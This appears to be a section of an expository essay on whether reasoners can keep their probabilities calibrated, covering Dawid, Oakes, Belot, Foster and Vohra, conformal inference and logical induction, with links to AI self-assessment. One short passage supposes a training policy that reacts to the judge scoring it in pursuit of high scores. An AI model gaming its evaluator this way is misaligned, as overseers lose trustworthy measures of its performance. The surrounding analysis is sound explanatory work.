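Many of the agents in the previous section had to judge their own work without learning how earlier tasks had turned out, and most of their estimates were too high. Since the 1980s, statisticians and philosophers have asked whether any reasoner, however capable, can make sure its probabilities are accurate. The answer depends mainly on whether the reasoner learns how its predictions turned out.

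### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster that gives a probability of rain for the next day each evening and then sees the next day's weather. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning its beliefs obey the laws of probability and it updates them on everything it observes.

An auditor picks some days to test, using any rule that selects a day before its weather arrives. Among the days picked up to day k, let pₖ be the share with rain and πₖ the average forecast. Dawid proved that, if the auditor never stops picking days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to

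$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0$$

For example, if the auditor picks only days with forecasts near 30%, the forecaster is certain that rain will fall on about 30% of them in the long run. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, each day's error (the outcome minus the forecast) averages zero given everything it knew the evening before, so the errors cannot keep building up in one direction.

The theorem allows the selection to depend on the forecasts. A coherent agent that always takes the option with its highest estimate therefore expects no optimizer's curse, like the agent described earlier that shrinks its estimates using the right prior. But the theorem only covers what the agent expects, so if the agent's beliefs are wrong, the curse can still occur and the agent will not expect it.

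Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature it thinks the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding, and 80 of 100 days exceed the temperature named. By the forecaster's own beliefs, a result that lopsided has a chance of less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster must still attribute it to chance, because its beliefs rule out the possibility that it is miscalibrated.

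In a comment on Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane wrote that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, even though the forecast will probably be wrong within a week.

### An adversary that defeats any deterministic forecaster

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a single page. He let the weather depend on the forecast, so that after a forecast of x it rains with probability

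$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+\tfrac12 & \text{if } 0\le x\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 1-x & \text{if } \tfrac12<x\le 1\end{cases}$$

No forecast equals its own f(x). It rains after 80% of the forecasts of 30%, and after 30% of the forecasts of 70%.

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simpler adversary, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast therefore misses the outcome by at least 50 points, and the Brier score is at least 0.25. A forecaster that always says 50% does no better on calibration, because it then never rains. The adversary only has to know the forecast before choosing the weather, and it can compute any deterministic rule's forecast by running the rule itself.

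A policy in training reacts to the judge that scores it, unlike real weather, which does not react to forecasts. Such a policy is a milder threat than Oakes's adversary because it gains from high scores, not from the judge's errors as such.

### Is it rational to be certain of success?

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) turns Dawid's worry into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. In its example, an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. After each digit, it gives the probability that the whole string is periodic (one block of digits repeats for ever). The agent is *open-minded*, meaning that whatever it has seen so far, more digits could still move its probability above or below one half.

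An adversary can keep such an agent changing its mind forever. It repeats a block until the agent's probability of a periodic string rises above one half, then breaks the pattern until the probability falls below one half. It then treats everything so far as one long block and repeats that. Belot proved that the strings on which an open-minded agent never settles are typical in the topological sense, yet the agent must assign probability zero to encountering one of them. He objects that a theory of rationality should allow an agent to admit that it might fail.

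An outcome can be typical in this sense and still be improbable. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, give the example of a fair coin. Sequences in which half the tosses are heads in the long run have probability 1, but they are topologically rare. A critic can therefore deny that rational agents *must* expect typical failures. Nielsen and Stewart think Belot's argument survives this objection, because it needs only the weaker premise that agents are sometimes *permitted* to doubt that they will avoid such failures.

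They then defend a reply that Elga gives in *Bayesian humility* (2015). The theorem that the agent must be certain of reaching the truth assumes *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some philosophers already reject this rule because it excludes a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The tickets' probabilities would have to be equal and sum to one, but the sum is infinite if each is positive and zero if each is zero. Elga showed that an agent that doesn't follow the rule can coherently give a positive probability to never reaching the truth.

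Elga's reply permits humility but does not establish how much is appropriate. An agent that gives itself a 5% chance of failure needs a reason to choose 5% over 50%, and coherence does not provide one.

### Calibration against any sequence

A forecaster can stay calibrated against the simple adversary by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a randomising forecaster can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever sequence of events it faces. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and its whole history, but it cannot see the forecaster's random draw, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. If the adversary could see the forecast before choosing the outcome, randomising would not help.

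Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each evening to choose between 49% and 51%. The adversary has to choose the weather before the toss, so it can no longer arrange for rain to follow only the lower number. If it rains on half the days, both forecasts are off by about one point. If it rains more often, the forecaster can see from the outcomes that both forecasts are too low, and moves up. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a full procedure that randomises only between two forecasts very close to each other.

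Hart (2015) outlines a short proof of the general result, which he found in 1995. If the forecaster is limited to a finite grid of probabilities and a finite number of days, the contest is a finite zero-sum game. A forecaster who knew the adversary's strategy could announce the true chance of rain, rounded to the grid. The minimax theorem then implies that one randomised strategy does as well against every adversary, without knowing which it faces.

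This result depends on outcomes, because the forecaster needs to know how often it rained after each forecast to tell which way to adjust. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the best error anyone can guarantee with randomised forecasts on a grid generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many outcomes.

### Gaining calibration without losing information

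Calibration is poor evidence of knowledge, because anyone can achieve it this way. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

A forecaster who ran Foster and Vohra's procedure would also have to ignore whatever it knew about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore looked for a way to correct an existing forecaster without losing its ability to distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. Its Brier score is 0.0625, all of it from miscalibration.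 After one day of each kind, the corrected forecasts are 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one, with no further errors.

For any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, the corrected forecasts' Brier score is, in the long run, at least as good as the original forecaster's would have been if each of its forecasts had been replaced afterwards with the observed frequency for that forecast. This does not contradict Oakes, because the corrected forecasts need not be calibrated. If the original forecaster always forecasts 50%, the simple adversary can still make the corrected forecast wrong by about 50 points every day. The corrected Brier score then approaches 0.25, the original forecaster's score on the same days.

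Calibration is also useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. Calibration is equivalent to having no *regret* in the long run, which means that someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability could not have done better, on average, by switching to a different action whenever a particular forecast came up. The engineer who merges patches above a fixed confidence would have this assurance if the confidence were calibrated, but if the forecasts were uninformative, the best action might be to review every patch.

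### Adaptive conformal inference

A system can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers that should usually contain the right one. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets from past cases with known answers. It scores how well each candidate answer fits the model's prediction, and keeps the candidates that fit better than, say, the worst-fitting 10% of past right answers did. The set then contains the right answer about 90% of the time, provided the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition.

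Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the condition with feedback. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept, such as 0.1, and αₜ the working level that the method uses in round t. A lower working level gives a larger set. After each round the method updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

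Whatever the sequence of cases, the observed miss rate m over T rounds then satisfies

$$|m-\alpha|\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{d}{\gamma}\right)$$

where d is the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁.

The proof adds up the updates. Their total is the difference between the first working level and the last, which is limited because the level turns back soon after it leaves the range from 0 to 1. When the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. When it passes 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls.

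With a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, d is 0.9 and the bound is (1 + 0.9/0.01)/10,000 = 0.0091, so the miss rate must lie between 9.09% and 10.91%. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.091, and after 100 rounds it is 0.91, which allows any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, using the smaller step size of 0.005. A version with a fixed level failed badly on some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage over two-year windows strayed from 90% by only about as much as chance alone would produce.

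The guarantee depends only on the record of hits and misses, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out. The bound holds even if developers retrain or replace the model, or a policy tries to defeat the method. But the method requires the true outcome of every round. An agent that learns results only for the tasks it accepts, as in the contract experiment described earlier, does not meet this requirement.

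The bound also covers only the average over all rounds. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 tasks are easy and 1,000 are hard, and the sets miss on every hard task and no easy one. The miss rate is exactly 10%, but a user with a hard task gets no protection. A method that gave every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and an empty set in the tenth would also meet the target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) partly addresses the averaging problem by providing bounds for shorter stretches of time, but these bounds do not separate hard tasks from easy ones within a stretch.

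Holding the long-run miss rate too close to its target has a drawback when the data are stable. Over a million rounds, even an ideal method with exactly a 10% chance of missing each time will typically stray from 100,000 misses by about 300. The bound above limits the difference to 91, so the method must sometimes make its sets larger or smaller merely to offset a run of luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that this drawback is unavoidable for any method that must bring the miss rate to its target faster than 1/√T. A method with a looser constraint can keep the long-run guarantee and, when the data are stable, settle down about as fast as ordinary conformal prediction.

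### Two situations that look the same

Without outcomes, there is a simple limit on what any system can achieve. Suppose a system meets two situations that are identical in everything it can observe, including its own internal activations. It is right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. It must give the same estimate c in both, and the larger of its two errors is at least their average:

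$$\max\bigl(|0.9-c|,\,|c-0.5|\bigr)\;\ge\;\frac{|0.9-c|+|c-0.5|}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{0.9-0.5}{2}=0.2$$

The best it can do is say 70% and be off by 20 points in each situation. Randomising does not help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors. Thinking for longer or drawing more samples does not help either if the results look the same in both situations.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in one situation and 50% of the time in another, and cannot tell them apart. An estimate of 70% is calibrated overall if the situations are equally common. If the harder one grows to nine cases in ten, accuracy falls to 54% and the estimate is 16 points too high, but the system cannot detect this without feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if it gets feedback. Without feedback,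 on a set of exchangeable events, it expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent. For example, it might give each of 1,000 answers a 70% chance of being right because it thinks they all come from the same situation but doesn't know which. It is then nearly certain that the share of right answers will not be close to 70%, because it expects a share near either 90% or 50%.

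Belot gives a similar example with a coin. Endless tosses will reveal whether it favours heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter, because the tosses would look the same for all three.

Language models come close to this situation when they have learned a misconception as firmly as a fact, as with the medical questions described earlier. A model's internal states are seldom identical in two real cases, and a probe may find a difference that doesn't show up in the model's stated confidence. Even then, someone needs graded answers to learn how accurate the model is when each internal pattern appears.

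Graded answers from the current situation are the most direct way to tell the two situations apart, and a few are enough. Suppose the system grades 20 answers against a reliable key and concludes that its accuracy is 90% if at least 15 are right, and 50% otherwise. It will be mistaken about 2% of the time if the true figure is 50% and about 1% if it is 90%. Other evidence also works if it differs between the two situations, such as a test suite that runs the code, a measurement of the quantity the system predicted, or an independent source that does not share the misconception. A second model trained on the same text may share it, in which case its agreement would be weak evidence.

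A developer can also replace evidence with an assumption. Gibbs and Candès describe an earlier method whose designers had no data from the new setting, so they assumed a limit on the size of the shift and chose a level cautious enough to cover it. The guarantee depends on the actual shift staying within that limit.

### Revising a belief in the light of one's record

Once a system has a record, it still has to decide how to use it. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a rule for this. If a reasoner believes q with confidence x, and learns that claims it believes with confidence x are true with frequency y, its new confidence in q should be y:

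$$P\bigl(q\mid P(q)=x\ \text{and}\ \Pr(q\mid P(q)=x)=y\bigr)=y$$

A forecaster whose 30% forecasts have come true 20% of the time should lower its next 30% forecast to 20%. This principle applies recalibration to a reasoner's own beliefs. Developers can also repeat recalibration during training.

Dawid had considered an almost identical proposal and judged it incoherent for a forecaster who sees each outcome as it happens. Such a forecaster already knew its record when it said 30%. If it now says 20%, it has given the same event two probabilities on the same information. Roush's rule makes sense for a reasoner who failed to take its record into account the first time, as people and language models usually do.

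Dawid thought the difficulty was harmless for a constructed statistical system, because nobody regards such a system as infallible. Its users apply it tentatively, and modify or replace it when its predictions conflict with reality. He concluded that people should treat their own beliefs the same way, though he admitted nothing guarantees that the replacement will do better.

The rule also doesn't specify which record to use. A model may be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but on only 50% of those about rare diseases. For a question about a rare disease, the narrower record is more relevant but contains fewer cases.

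### Logical induction

The results so far concern events such as rain. A reasoner can also be unsure of things it could in principle work out, such as whether a long program will halt. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an idealised process that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims while a separate process slowly proves more of them. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices, so a share in a claim with probability 0.70 costs 0.70 and pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. A process is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

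This condition leads to calibration. If only half of the claims priced at 0.70 were true, a trader could keep selling them and grow rich without limit. The share of true claims among those priced near 0.70 must therefore keep returning close to 70%, and if it settles, it settles there. The theorem gives a stronger result when proofs settle each claim in a series before the next one comes up. In that case, the average error goes to zero.

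The simple adversary's counterpart here is a claim that is true exactly when its current price is below 0.50. The prices of such claims approach 0.50. Traders cannot profit from the tiny differences that decide whether each claim is true, because their trades must change smoothly with the price. Foster's forecaster makes the same threshold less sharp by randomising between two nearby numbers.

Logical inductors also come to trust their future judgement. If an inductor supposes that its later self will give a claim a probability above 70%, it now gives the claim a probability of roughly 70% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this holds only when the inductor has limited-precision access to its later beliefs, so the condition is blurred near 70%.

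All these properties hold in the limit, and none guarantees that the probabilities will be accurate by a particular date. A limited loss can still be large, so the traders may need a very long time to correct a mistake. The process would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers.
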